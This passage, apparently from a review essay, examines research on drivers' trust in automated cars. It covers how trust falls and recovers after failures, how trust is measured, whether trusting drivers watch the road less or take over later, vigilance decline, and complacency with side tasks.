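The current trial is *t*, and *t*−1 is the one before it. The number φ₁ is the share of the previous trust that carries over. A₁ is the effect of how well the plant performs, and A₂ is the negative effect of a fault. The terms with φ₂ and φ₃ capture any delayed effects of the previous trial's performance and faults, and *a*(*t*) is the part of trust that the other terms don't explain.

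Suppose, with invented numbers, that trust settles at 8 while the plant runs well, that 60% of it carries over from one trial to the next, and that a fault lowers it by 3 points. If we ignore the delayed effects, trust falls from 8 to 5 and then climbs to 6.2, 6.9, 7.4 and 7.6 over the next four trials. After ten faultless trials, it is within 0.02 points of 8. The equation has no term for the total number of faults a person has seen, so someone whose trust followed it would return to 8 after every isolated fault, whether faults came every 50 trials or every 5,000.

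The equation describes ratings rather than choices. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a dissertation from the same research, Lee (1992) modeled when people used the automatic controllers. A similar equation that included self-confidence and individual biases accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation. The ratings may follow performance too closely, because the instructions asked participants to assess the plant's performance. Dekarske and colleagues warn that this could have led participants to ignore outside causes.

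Yang and colleagues measured individual changes in trust more closely, using a memory test rather than a car. In the test, 75 people tried to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from a computer that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each of 40 trials. Correct advice raised the rating by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

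When everything else about the trial was the same, a failure changed trust about three times as much as a success did. Some asymmetry is reasonable, though people often treat it as a bias, because a failure is stronger evidence about the car than a success. In the example of the two cars, a failure is 100 times as likely in the worse car, while a success is only about 1.001 times as likely in the better one.

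Even if a failure lowers trust three times as much as a success raises it, the drop may be too small. At that ratio, trust rises whenever the machine succeeds more than about three-quarters of the time. Drivers who adjusted their trust this way would trust the invented car more with every month of roadworks, although it fails there in one of every five events. Participants in the experiment ended with more trust at higher reliability (57, 74 and 82 points for the three levels), but they saw several failures within minutes.

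Kraus and colleagues tested whether trust in a car follows the same rise, fall and recovery. In their first study, 31 people played Tetris on a tablet in a driving simulator while a Level 3 car drove along a motorway and overtook other vehicles. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned midway, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road. The second study split 47 participants into four groups. Before driving, two of the groups learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. They also experienced such a stop in practice. The table gives average trust on a seven-point scale.

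| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | One rating later | Last overtaking manoeuvre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Study 1, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Study 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| Study 2, malfunction without advance information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Study 2, malfunction with advance information | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Among participants without advance information, trust fell by about half a point and recovered after one more overtaking manoeuvre. It hardly fell among those who knew what could happen, and the advance information had not significantly lowered their trust beforehand. This is encouraging for manufacturers who worry that disclosing a system's limits will put customers off, but the two groups had only 11 and 12 members. Kraus and colleagues also tested each group's trust over time separately, which is weaker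 evidence than comparing the two drops directly.

In the first study, trust fell after one takeover request and then recovered. After a second request near the end, it fell again and stayed down, from 5.72 to 5.02 in the group without a malfunction and from 5.99 to 5.50 in the other. It is odd that trust recovered more readily after a malfunction, since the car is designed to make takeover requests. However, participants gave only two more ratings after the second request, so the study could not have shown a later recovery.

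*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested a more alarming failure. Forty people took three simulated motorway drives of about 15 minutes each in a Level 3 car, and could watch YouTube videos during the drives. Eight times per drive, the researchers asked them to rate their trust in the system "at the moment" from 1 to 7. In the third drive, the car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the trip. Trust fell by 31% on average after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be chance. In the early group, which had time to recover, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it eventually returned to its previous level. These drivers watched the road more when the failure began and went back to their videos once it was over.

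The first two drives compared low and high risk. In the second, heavy rain cut visibility, the car swerved slightly four times, and the participants believed that half of their pay depended on how the drive went. The changes were large:

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

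Drivers therefore adjust to conditions in the right direction. But the car also drove worse on the risky trip, so some of the lost trust was a response to its swerving rather than to the rain or the money. People who had just seen the car wander in heavy rain still spent more than a quarter of their time looking at a video.

### Should trust come all the way back?

Ebinger and colleagues treat the recovery of trust as a sign of good calibration, because trust fell when the car failed and rose when it worked again. If anything, they think trust recovered too slowly, since a driver who stays wary for a while loses the benefits of the automation. They suggest helping drivers readjust after a failure.

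A driver whose car struggles in a cloudburst has good reason to trust it again as soon as the sky clears. Such a quick recovery of trust is harder to justify if the failure was typical of how the car behaves. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, modeled trust using Bayesian inference, a method for revising beliefs in proportion to evidence. In its simplest form, this means keeping a tally of successes and failures. Suppose a driver's initial trust is equivalent to having seen 99 successes and one failure, and 400 faultless events follow. The tally is now 499 to 1, so the driver expects one failure in 500 events. Another failure makes it 499 to 2, or about one in 250. The driver then needs another 499 faultless events to get back to one in 500, more than the 400 it took to get there.

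By that standard, trust recovered far too fast among participants in both simulators. A trust rating is not a probability, but on any scale that falls as the expected number of failures rises, the rating should return to its earlier level only when the expected number of failures does.

Drivers had less reason to regain full trust in the swerving car. Nobody had told them why it swerved, so they had no grounds for thinking the cause had gone, and a few quiet minutes are weak evidence about a car that has just left its lane twice. However, they were asked about their trust "at the moment", which may have encouraged them to ignore the longer run. They also believed that each drive used a different version of the system, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have been warier the next day. The malfunction in the study by Kraus and colleagues was milder. The car detected the problem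 and stopped safely, which a driver could reasonably take as evidence that its emergency procedure works.

A harmless outcome can also make a failure look less serious than it was. In the picture test by Yang and colleagues, trust fell by 5.0 points when wrong advice led people to a wrong answer, but by 3.7 when they ignored wrong advice and got the answer right. Similarly, a driver who corrects the car's swerve in time may conclude that the car is fairly safe, even though the driver prevented the crash.

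People take some account of what caused a problem. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) cites work by Luo in which problems inside an automated vehicle, such as a failed sensor, affected trust more than outside ones, such as a detour around roadworks. People also differ in how their trust changes. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) distinguishes "rational decision makers" from "oscillators" and "disbelievers", so average trust may recover fully even if some people never regain theirs and others never lose it.

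After most failures, a driver's trust should probably recover only partially. A driver who knows that white lorries can confuse the sensors may trust the car as much as before on an empty road, but should stay wary beside a white lorry. Neither simulator study could detect this difference, because both asked about trust in the system as a whole. A driver who has learned exactly where the car is weak could give a rating of 5.7 before and after a failure, and so could one who has learned nothing. Researchers could tell the two apart by bringing drivers back to the kind of place where the car failed and asking about their trust again.

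## Do drivers who trust the car more watch the road less?

Drivers who trust the car more probably do watch the road less, but the link looks modest. If overtrust were the main reason drivers look away, correcting it would make them watch the road more. Most experiments that test the link are small, and their results conflict, partly because different measures of trust don't always give the same result.

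### How researchers measure trust

Most researchers measure trust by asking people about it. In research on AI, the most popular questionnaire is still the one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury, which mixes statements about trust and distrust. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested whether it should produce a single score or separate scores for trust and distrust. They showed each of 1,485 Americans a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, with one system working well and the other failing. When the car was the one that failed, the staged video showed it approaching a crossing, where it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

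The questionnaire easily separated the good car from the bad one. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one, while average distrust was 2.90 and 4.95. But a single scale fitted the answers poorly. Its RMSEA, a standard index of misfit, was 0.157, and researchers look for a value below 0.06. Separate scales for trust and distrust scored 0.103, which is still too high, though they passed two other tests of fit. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately and never combining them. They accept that the familiar problem with negatively worded statements could explain why two scales fit better.

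Jian and colleagues originally found a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust (−1 would make them exact opposites). Scharowski and colleagues found −0.70, but even this overstates the link among people judging the same system, because it pools reactions to good and bad systems. The averages and spreads for each video imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same one. A study comparing drivers of one car could therefore rank those drivers' trust differently depending on whether it counts the statements about distrust.

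Questionnaires also miss changes in trust during the drive, since drivers usually answer afterwards and about the system as a whole. The dissertation *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* (2020) introduced a newer questionnaire that asks about trust in a particular situation. This questionnaire may not add much, since its scores correlated at 0.85 with those from the older one in the video experiment.

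An eye tracker can continuously record where a driver looks without interrupting them. It can measure the share of time they look at the road, or how often their eyes switch between the road and something else, but it can't show why they looked. Researchers also infer trust from how drivers use the system, such as whether they take over unprompted, how much of a side task they complete or how long they wait before steering. All of these measures also depend on workload and on how much the driver wants to finish the side task. A tired driver who relies on a car he distrusts would appear to trust it on several of them.

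Bodily signals such as heart rate and brain activity are harder for a driver to control, but also harder to interpret. In *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 13 people while a simulated car drove normally, aggressively or hesitantly. Participants reported significantly lower trust only when the car drove aggressively. Frontal brain activity fell in the aggressive and hesitant drives, and the number of long looks rose from 115 in the normal drive to 201 in the hesitant one.

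These signals may have picked up a loss of trust that the questionnaire missed, or they may have reflected something else, such as effort or impatience. The hesitant car crept along and made long stops on the same route, so its drive presumably took longer and left more time for long looks. The average look was shorter than in the normal drive. Researchers need other evidence to tell whether a signal that changes when stated trust doesn't is a better measure of trust or doesn't measure it at all.

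### Trust and the driver's eyes

Much of the case for a link goes back to Hergeth and colleagues (2016), who tracked the eyes of 35 people in a driving simulator while the car drove itself and they did a visually demanding side task. People who reported more trust tended to check on the automation less often, and people whose trust grew during the session tended to check less as it went on. The second result compares people with themselves, so it can't simply reflect a difference between, say, relaxed and anxious personalities.

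For *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) gave 90 potential participants a trust questionnaire and invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting into a simulator. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway at 130 km/h, and participants were free to read, text or play games on a tablet. The more trusting group spent less time watching the road and more time on other activities.

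Comparing trusting drivers with distrustful ones makes the link between trust and looking away seem stronger than it would among ordinary drivers, most of whom fall somewhere in the middle. The groups also differed by sex, as 14 of the 20 trusting drivers were men and 14 of the 20 distrustful ones were women. One of the nine statements on the questionnaire was about being able to focus confidently on other activities instead of monitoring the road. Manchon and colleagues therefore selected drivers partly on whether they said they would look away, which is the behaviour they then measured.

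The participants also had no safety reason to watch the road. The simulated car was a Level 4 system, which does not need a driver to be ready, and they could not take over. Their behaviour is better evidence of how people choose to spend a journey when they don't have to drive than of whether someone supervising a Level 2 car would neglect that duty.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, put 34 people in a Peugeot 308 surrounded by a projected road and gave them no side task. The car drove itself for parts of the trip and handed control back at various points. A tablet showed information such as the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. After the drive, participants answered a single question rating their trust from 1 to 7.

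Cai and colleagues found no significant relation between trust and how long drivers looked through the windscreen, whether the car or the person was driving. If anything, the more trusting drivers looked out slightly longer while the car drove. They took longer to first look at the central mirror, but trust did not significantly affect how long they looked at it or at the speedometer. The researchers nonetheless conclude that trust shifted attention away from monitoring.

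Cai and colleagues base much of that conclusion on looks at the tablet, which they treat as similar to a secondary task. But the tablet displayed the state of the automation, so a driver reading it may have been supervising the car. While the car was driving, drivers with trust well below average looked at the tablet for about as long as drivers with trust well above average, and those in the middle looked least. Across three measures of gaze, the study tested 78 coefficients for trust. Eight were significant, and chance alone would produce about four.

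The clearest evidence that drivers who trust the car more watch the road less comes from studies that gave them something else to look at. Participants in the Peugeot had no side task and had to stay focused on driving, and they looked through the windscreen for about as long under automation as when driving by hand. Perhaps trust matters mainly when something else competes for the driver's attention.

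The basis of the trust may also matter. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three experiments on automation outside cars and scored trust separately on the three bases that Lee and See had distinguished: performance, process (how the automation works) and purpose (what its designers intended). People who trusted the automation's performance more looked at it less, but trust in its process or purpose showed no such relation. A questionnaire that adds all three into one score could therefore make a real link between trust and attention look weaker than it is.

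### Trust and the takeover

A driver who looks away does no harm if they can still take over in time. In *Fully Automated Driving*, Payre, Cestac and Delhomme (2016) tested whether trust delays the takeover. In a simulator, 69 drivers practised using an automated car, half of them with more elaborate training than the rest, and later had to recover control in an emergency. After simple practice, the more trusting drivers reacted more slowly. The researchers found no such correlation after elaborate practice and concluded that better training might offset the effect of overtrust.

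That may be right, but a significant correlation in only one group does not show that the groups differ. With about 35 people in each group, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.33 to be significant. The true correlation could have been the same in both groups, with the measured correlation just above 0.33 in one and just below it in the other.

*From Overtrust to Distrust* (*Applied Sciences*, 2025) examined side tasks and takeovers together. Twenty-six students in South Korea practised for five minutes in a simulated Level 3 car, then faced four takeover requests, for a broken-down vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian. Until each request came, they tapped targets on a tablet as fast as they could. People who trusted the car more hit more targets per second. The correlation was 0.43, so trust accounted for about 19% of the variation in that rate.

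The evidence for this link is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a less than 0.1% probability that chance alone would produce such a correlation, but for 26 independent people the figure would be about 3%, so they evidently counted each person several times. Trust and tapping speed both rose early in the session, so practice could explain some of the correlation. When the researchers split the participants into more trusting and less trusting groups, the groups' output did not differ significantly.

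They also found no significant difference in takeover times between the two groups, but the study was too small to rule out a modest delay. The paper gives a 90% interval from 0.2 seconds faster to 0.5 seconds slower, but this compares everyone's last takeover with their first, so it doesn't measure the difference between trusting and distrustful drivers. The researchers measured the time until the driver first moved a control, so someone who reacted quickly but steered badly would have scored well.

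Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, found that the trust drivers report can differ from the trust their behaviour seems to show. Thirty people, with an average age of 26, each completed three simulated drives of about ten minutes. The car kept its lane and speed but could not steer around stopped vehicles. During the drives, participants searched a touchscreen for a letter Q among letter Os. They earned a point for each Q they found, and lost 15 points for getting within 76 metres of a stopped car before changing lanes and 25 for a crash or emergency braking. The highest scorers won cash.

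In one drive the car gave no messages. In another, a voice announced each stopped vehicle. In a third, the voice also told the driver to take control or said that no action was needed.

| | No message | Announcement only | Announcement and instruction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated trust (questionnaire score) | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Time to take over after the stopped car appeared | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
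| Distance from the stopped car when changing lanes | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Drivers reported practically the same trust with and without the instruction, but with it they waited almost two seconds longer to take over. Petersen and colleagues had planned to treat a longer wait as a sign of trust. By that measure, drivers trusted the car least when it made only the announcement, but on the questionnaire they reported the least trust when it was silent.

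A simpler possible explanation is that drivers were just waiting to be told to take control. The instruction came about nine seconds after the stopped car appeared, and drivers acted about one second later. Petersen and colleagues themselves suggest that trust had little to do with the delay for some participants.

Gaze seems to fit the questionnaire better, because drivers looked at the road most in the drive where they trusted the car least. But in that drive they got no warnings about stopped vehicles, so they had to look up more often to spot them or lose points, however much they trusted the car. The other gaze measure, how often drivers switched between the road and the screen, did not differ significantly. Neither did heart rate or its variability, and those readings are doubtful anyway because the average variability was around 600 milliseconds, when seated adults usually show less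 than 100.

### Why the results disagree

The disagreement extends beyond cars. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A change that greatly increases drivers' stated trust in a car may therefore have a much smaller effect on their behaviour.

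Small samples alone could explain many of the mixed results about cars. If the true correlation between trust and watching the road were −0.3, a study of 35 people, which is about the usual size, would have only about a 40% chance of finding a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 85 people. The studies that did find the link would exaggerate it, because with 35 people only a correlation stronger than about −0.33 counts as significant.

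Weak measures make this worse. If the true correlation between trust and attention were −0.5, but random error accounted for 40% of the variation in both the trust ratings and the gaze records, the observed correlation would be only −0.3. Answers to a single question after a long drive, as in the study by Cai and colleagues, probably contain a lot of error. Some measures also have systematic faults that a larger sample would not fix, such as a takeover time that depends on when a voice speaks.

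Simulators probably make the link harder to see too. A distrustful driver on a real motorway has a strong reason to look up, but in a simulator the worst outcome is the embarrassment of crashing or the loss of 25 points. People who would never look away from a real road may do so there, which would make trusting and distrustful drivers behave more alike. Simulators could also exaggerate the link, if trusting people treat the exercise as a game and anxious people take it seriously. Without comparable measurements on real roads, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

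Drivers also look away for reasons unrelated to trust. Several of these experiments gave people such a reason by paying them for the side task or telling them to do it as fast as possible. Outside the laboratory, a driver may be bored on a long, empty motorway, pick up the phone out of habit, or have a customer waiting for an answer. Trust may still make it easier to give in to these temptations, which would fit the stronger results in studies with side tasks.

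Correlations also don't show whether trust causes inattention or inattention causes trust. A driver who looks away ten times without consequence may trust the car more as a result. The experiment by Körber and colleagues described earlier is more informative because the researchers changed drivers' trust through the introductions they gave them. It is good evidence that raising trust can cause inattention, but it doesn't show how much everyday inattention comes from trust.

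### What a designer can infer from a glance

Hergeth and colleagues thought that, with further refinement, cars might eventually be able to infer a driver's trust from their gaze. Wintersberger and Riener wanted cars to correct trust automatically. *From Overtrust to Distrust* proposes that a car could infer too much or too little trust from signs such as unusually slow progress on a side task.

A correlation of 0.3 between trust and looking away would be little help in judging how much an individual driver trusts the car. A driver who looks away more than average would have about a 60% chance of trusting the car more than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. At 0.43, the correlation for side-task output among the Korean students, the chance would be about 64%. If a car warned all such drivers about overtrust, more than a third of the warnings would be wrong.

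Overtrust depends on what the car can do at that moment as well as on how much the driver trusts it, so even a perfect measure of trust would not reveal it. A driver who watches a film in a traffic jam is using conditional automation as intended, but doing the same under supervised automation is dangerous, however much or little the driver trusts the car. Watching the road doesn't prove distrust, since the driver may be careful, carsick or enjoying the view.

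Changes in how often one driver looks at the road are better evidence of trust than comparisons between drivers. If someone used to look up at every motorway junction and gradually stops, while the traffic and the side task stay much the same, growing trust is a reasonable guess. The car could check by asking the driver at the end of the trip. If the same driver stops looking up on the morning of a work deadline, the deadline is the more likely explanation, and a message about the limits of the sensors would probably not help.

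If a driver has been looking at a phone for five seconds, a designer can much more safely infer that the driver hasn't been watching the road than infer why. A supervised car can prompt the driver to look up, whatever the reason.

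## What happens to attention while the car drives?

Inattention is much harder to detect in a driver who is facing the road than in one who is looking at a phone. In one test-track experiment, 21 people hit an obstacle while looking at it.

Drivers of automated cars may pay poor attention even when they have nothing else to do, because a working machine is dull to watch. They may also divide their attention between the road and a side task. Locking the phone would help with divided attention, but it wouldn't help a driver who is looking through the windscreen but thinking about something else.

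### Watching with nothing else to do

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention for a long time while little happens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research, notes that vigilance often declines against people's will. The psychologist Norman Mackworth measured this decline in the 1940s, prompted by the problems of wartime radar operators. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock face and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed more of these double jumps as time went on.

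McWilliams and Ward (2021) report in *Underload on the Road*, a review of studies of partly automated driving, that performance falls mainly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. They point out that supervised automation combines the conditions that produce this decline, which are long stretches of monitoring, low demands and rare events. They cite an analysis of one system on real roads in which drivers had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles, or once every two to three and a half hours at 70 mph.

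In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee and colleagues had participants sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards that the automation might not handle. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to the ones they did detect.

Two common explanations for the decline are passive fatigue, in which holding attention on an undemanding task gradually wears it down, and mind wandering, in which attention stays strong but moves to the driver's own thoughts. McWilliams and Ward find support for both, and cite a study in which drivers reported more mind wandering after automated driving than after manual driving.

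The evidence on effort is mixed. Drivers in several of the studies that McWilliams and Ward reviewed rated automated driving as less work than manual driving, but Greenlee's participants found the monitoring demanding and stressful. This may be because Greenlee's participants had instructions to search every scene for hazards, which is more tiring than just sitting in a car that drives itself. If so, drivers who find supervised automation relaxing may not really be supervising it.

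These findings may not fully apply to a real motorway. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between classic vigilance tasks and those used in driving studies. Greenlee's participants also met 15 critical events in 40 minutes by McWilliams and Ward's count, or about one every two and a half minutes. Drivers who have to step in every two or three hours meet about one-fiftieth as many in the same time. Laboratory research generally finds that rarer events are harder to catch, so the simulator may understate the problem. However, a real road also has scenery, passengers and the prospect of a crash to keep a driver awake.

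In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues found a similar pattern on the road. People drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both by hand and with the Level 2 system on, while responding to a detection task. Their performance on the task worsened over time in both modes, but more with the automation on. Responses were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attributed to differences in the cars' interfaces. Slower responses to a test signal are a sign that drivers had less attention available, but they don't show that drivers would fail to notice a hazard such as a lorry.

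*No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands* reports another road study with the same four models: a 2018 Tesla Model 3, a 2018 Cadillac CT6, a 2018 Volvo XC90 and a 2019 Nissan Rogue. It found that arousal and cognitive demands did not differ between manual and partly automated driving. This need not contradict Biondi and colleagues, because two drives can be equally demanding on average even if attention declines faster in one. Also, the heart recordings this study used may miss a change that shows up in response times.

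*Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) reports a similar comparison in the laboratory. According to a summary in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), people detected hazards about equally well overall in manual and automated driving, but their performance declined more over 40 minutes under automation. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. A ten-minute test of a new car could therefore miss most of this decline.

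### Looking at the obstacle and waiting for the car

To respond to a hazard, a driver needs what researchers call "situation awareness", which means knowing what is happening around you. In the best-known account, by Mica Endsley, this involves perceiving the things that matter, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. A driver can lose any of the three. For example, someone who has just looked up from a phone may not yet have seen the stopped car ahead, and someone who has watched it for ten seconds may still wrongly predict how their own car will respond.

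*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the driver's role using definitions by Natasha Merat and colleagues. A driver who physically controls the car and monitors the road is "in the loop". One who only monitors is "on the loop", and one who doesn't monitor is "out of the loop", even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues see these as regions on a continuum. Supervised automation, at least in its hands-off form, depends on drivers staying on the loop for hours.

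Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested whether that is enough in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. In the relevant experiment, 76 people each spent 30 minutes in a 2016 Volvo XC90, following another car on a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat worked the controls, so the "automation" drove almost perfectly. The researchers told participants to supervise constantly and said the system could not handle some things, such as objects in the lane. Reminders brought participants' eyes back to the road if they looked away too long or too often.

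Then the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, about three seconds away. The test car gave no warning and did not brake. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object.

The object first came into view over a crest about 11 seconds before the car reached it, then disappeared behind the car ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues went through the video frame by frame and found that all but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet only about two-thirds of the drivers who crashed put a hand on the wheel before the impact, only about half started to steer, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% said they had expected the car to act.

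Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, which is half of the classic advice, made no visible difference here. Nine of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 without it (26%). Those with their hands on the wheel didn't steer any earlier either. Holding the wheel may matter more when the car drifts sideways, since the driver can feel the movement and resist it. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than off it.

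Trust, by contrast, was strongly related to whether drivers crashed and when they steered. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who said they had trusted the car to handle the situation. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, though with a group that small the true rate could still be as high as about 11%. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, and the typical low-trust driver 1.9 seconds before. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds between them.

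Pipkorn and colleagues attribute the delay to what drivers expect. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle appears to grow, slowly at first and then very fast. Someone driving by hand acts when it has grown more than it should. A supervisor who expects the car to brake also expects the obstacle to grow for a while first, so they tolerate more growth before concluding that something is wrong, and by then it may be too late to steer.

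This is persuasive, but the drivers rated their trust after the event, and the answers of those who crashed may have been coloured by knowing that they had just hit something. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object. The experiment does show that drivers can fail to act even when their eyes are on the obstacle at the critical moment. But 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road during the previous half-hour, so it doesn't show that false expectations can fool a driver who has been fully attentive all along.

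Lee and colleagues found that drivers reacted later to hazards when using automation, a delay that expecting the car to react can hardly explain. In a simulator, 48 people drove through a town at 30 mph, by hand and with hands-off supervised automation, and met pedestrians and oncoming cars that sometimes moved into their path. The researchers told them plainly that the automation could not respond to any hazard. The table shows when drivers first braked or steered, relative to the moment the hazard became real. Negative numbers mean they acted before that moment.

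| Hazard | Driving by hand | Supervised automation | Delay under automation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pedestrian from the left | −0.58 s | 0.39 s | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s | 0.66 s | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car turning across | −1.64 s | −0.59 s | 1.05 s |

Drivers first looked at these three hazards equally early in both modes, but took longer to act after looking when the automation was on. They more often waited to see whether a pedestrian would step out, whereas with the automation off they tended to slow down or steer away beforehand. Part of the delay may be the time it takes to move idle hands and feet. Part may be reluctance to brake, because touching the brake switched off the system and participants then had to turn it on again. At 30 mph, a car travels 13 metres for each second of delay.

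The hazards in that simulator came about once a minute and each drive lasted nine minutes, so boredom can't have played much part. Drivers were slower to act even when they were fresh and knew the car would do nothing.

### Complacency as a choice about where to look

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey brought many of these observations together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In their account, complacency arises when a person's manual tasks compete with an automated one for attention. Because attention is limited and the machine performs its task reliably, watching the machine less seems safest. The operator attends instead to the work that will visibly suffer without attention.

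Unlike the decline in vigilance, complacency in this sense requires a competing task. This fits the flight simulation described earlier, in which people relied too heavily on an automated monitor only when they also had other tasks to do by hand. It also makes complacency look less like a character flaw. When Anna answers a message on a clear motorway, she is treating the car roughly as an efficient manager treats a dependable colleague, but this is a mistake because the car's next failure may kill her.

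Parasuraman and Manzey also describe how the habit of skipping checks reinforces itself. Each time a driver skips a check and nothing goes wrong, skipping the next one feels more reasonable. Since a good car seldom fails, nearly every skipped check passes without incident. The driver may end up checking far too rarely without ever deciding to.

*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* cites several studies to support the view that drivers who have become less vigilant are likely to stop monitoring and turn to something else. A bored driver may pick up a phone, which then takes up their remaining attention. Someone who studies only phone use could blame the phone for a lapse that began with boredom.

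### Doing two things at once, or taking turns

Some side tasks hardly disturb driving and others wreck it, even when they feel equally hard. Christopher Wickens's multiple-resource theory explains why. It holds that the mind has several separate pools of capacity, and that two tasks interfere when they are demanding and draw on the same pools. Wickens distinguishes the pools in four ways:

- by the stage of the work, with perceiving and thinking on one side and responding on the other
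- by the sense involved, chiefly sight or hearing
- by the kind of material, which may be verbal or spatial
- within sight, by whether the eyes must focus on detail or only take in the surroundings.

Watching the road is a visual and spatial task, and steering uses the hands. Listening to a podcast is auditory and verbal, so it overlaps with driving very little. Texting is also verbal, but reading a message takes the eyes and answering it takes the hands, so texting disrupts driving far more than listening does, even if the podcast is harder to understand. A conversation can also interfere with driving without using the eyes or hands. An argument over a hands-free phone, for example, may demand so much thought that little attention is left for the road.

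Wandtner's dissertation, *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving* (2018), applied the theory to conditional automation in four simulator studies. Tasks that used both the eyes and the hands impaired takeovers most, particularly when drivers first had to put down something they were holding. A listening and speaking task did little harm. In a further study, a task's mental demand also mattered, as the theory predicts.

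A driver can listen to a podcast while watching the road, though interference makes both a little worse. Reading a message on a phone means alternating between the phone and the road, because the eyes can focus on only one at a time. The road gets full attention for a few seconds and then almost none, so the length of each glance at the phone matters as much as the total time spent looking at it.

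Suppose a hazard may appear at any moment, and a driver notices it at once if they are looking at the road, and otherwise the next time they look up. The table compares three hypothetical drivers.

| Pattern of looking | Time on the road | Average delay | Longest delay | Hazards noticed over 3 s late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 s phone, 2 s road | 50% | 0.5 s | 2 s | 0% |
| 6 s phone, 6 s road | 50% | 1.5 s | 6 s | 25% |
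| 6 s phone, 18 s road | 75% | 0.75 s | 6 s | 12.5% |

The first two drivers watch the road for the same share of the time, but the one who takes long looks at the phone takes three times as long on average to notice a hazard. The third driver watches the road much more than the first but notices one in eight hazards more than three seconds late. In the test-track experiment, drivers had only about three seconds to react after the car ahead moved away. A study that reports only the share of time spent watching the road would rank the third driver as the safest.

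Some evidence supports the generous assumption that drivers notice a hazard as soon as they look up. Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016), in *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, gave people visual side tasks of various lengths and then showed them a road scene. The time they spent looking away did not affect how many imminent hazards they detected or how quickly they detected them. The researchers suggest that a hazard straight ahead captures attention by itself. However, participants only had to press a button, so the result is little evidence of whether they could have chosen a safe escape route. A child on the pavement who might run out is also much less conspicuous than a stopped car.

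### When do drivers turn to something else?

Drivers take up more side tasks as the car takes over more of the driving. *Control task substitution in semi-automated driving* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2012) reports a simulator study in which drivers could use DVDs, magazines, snacks, puzzles, make-up and a radio as they liked. Each person made three drives of 55 miles on a quiet motorway, each lasting about 45 minutes. They drove first by hand, then with help with either speed or steering, and finally with both, and they did more side tasks at each step.

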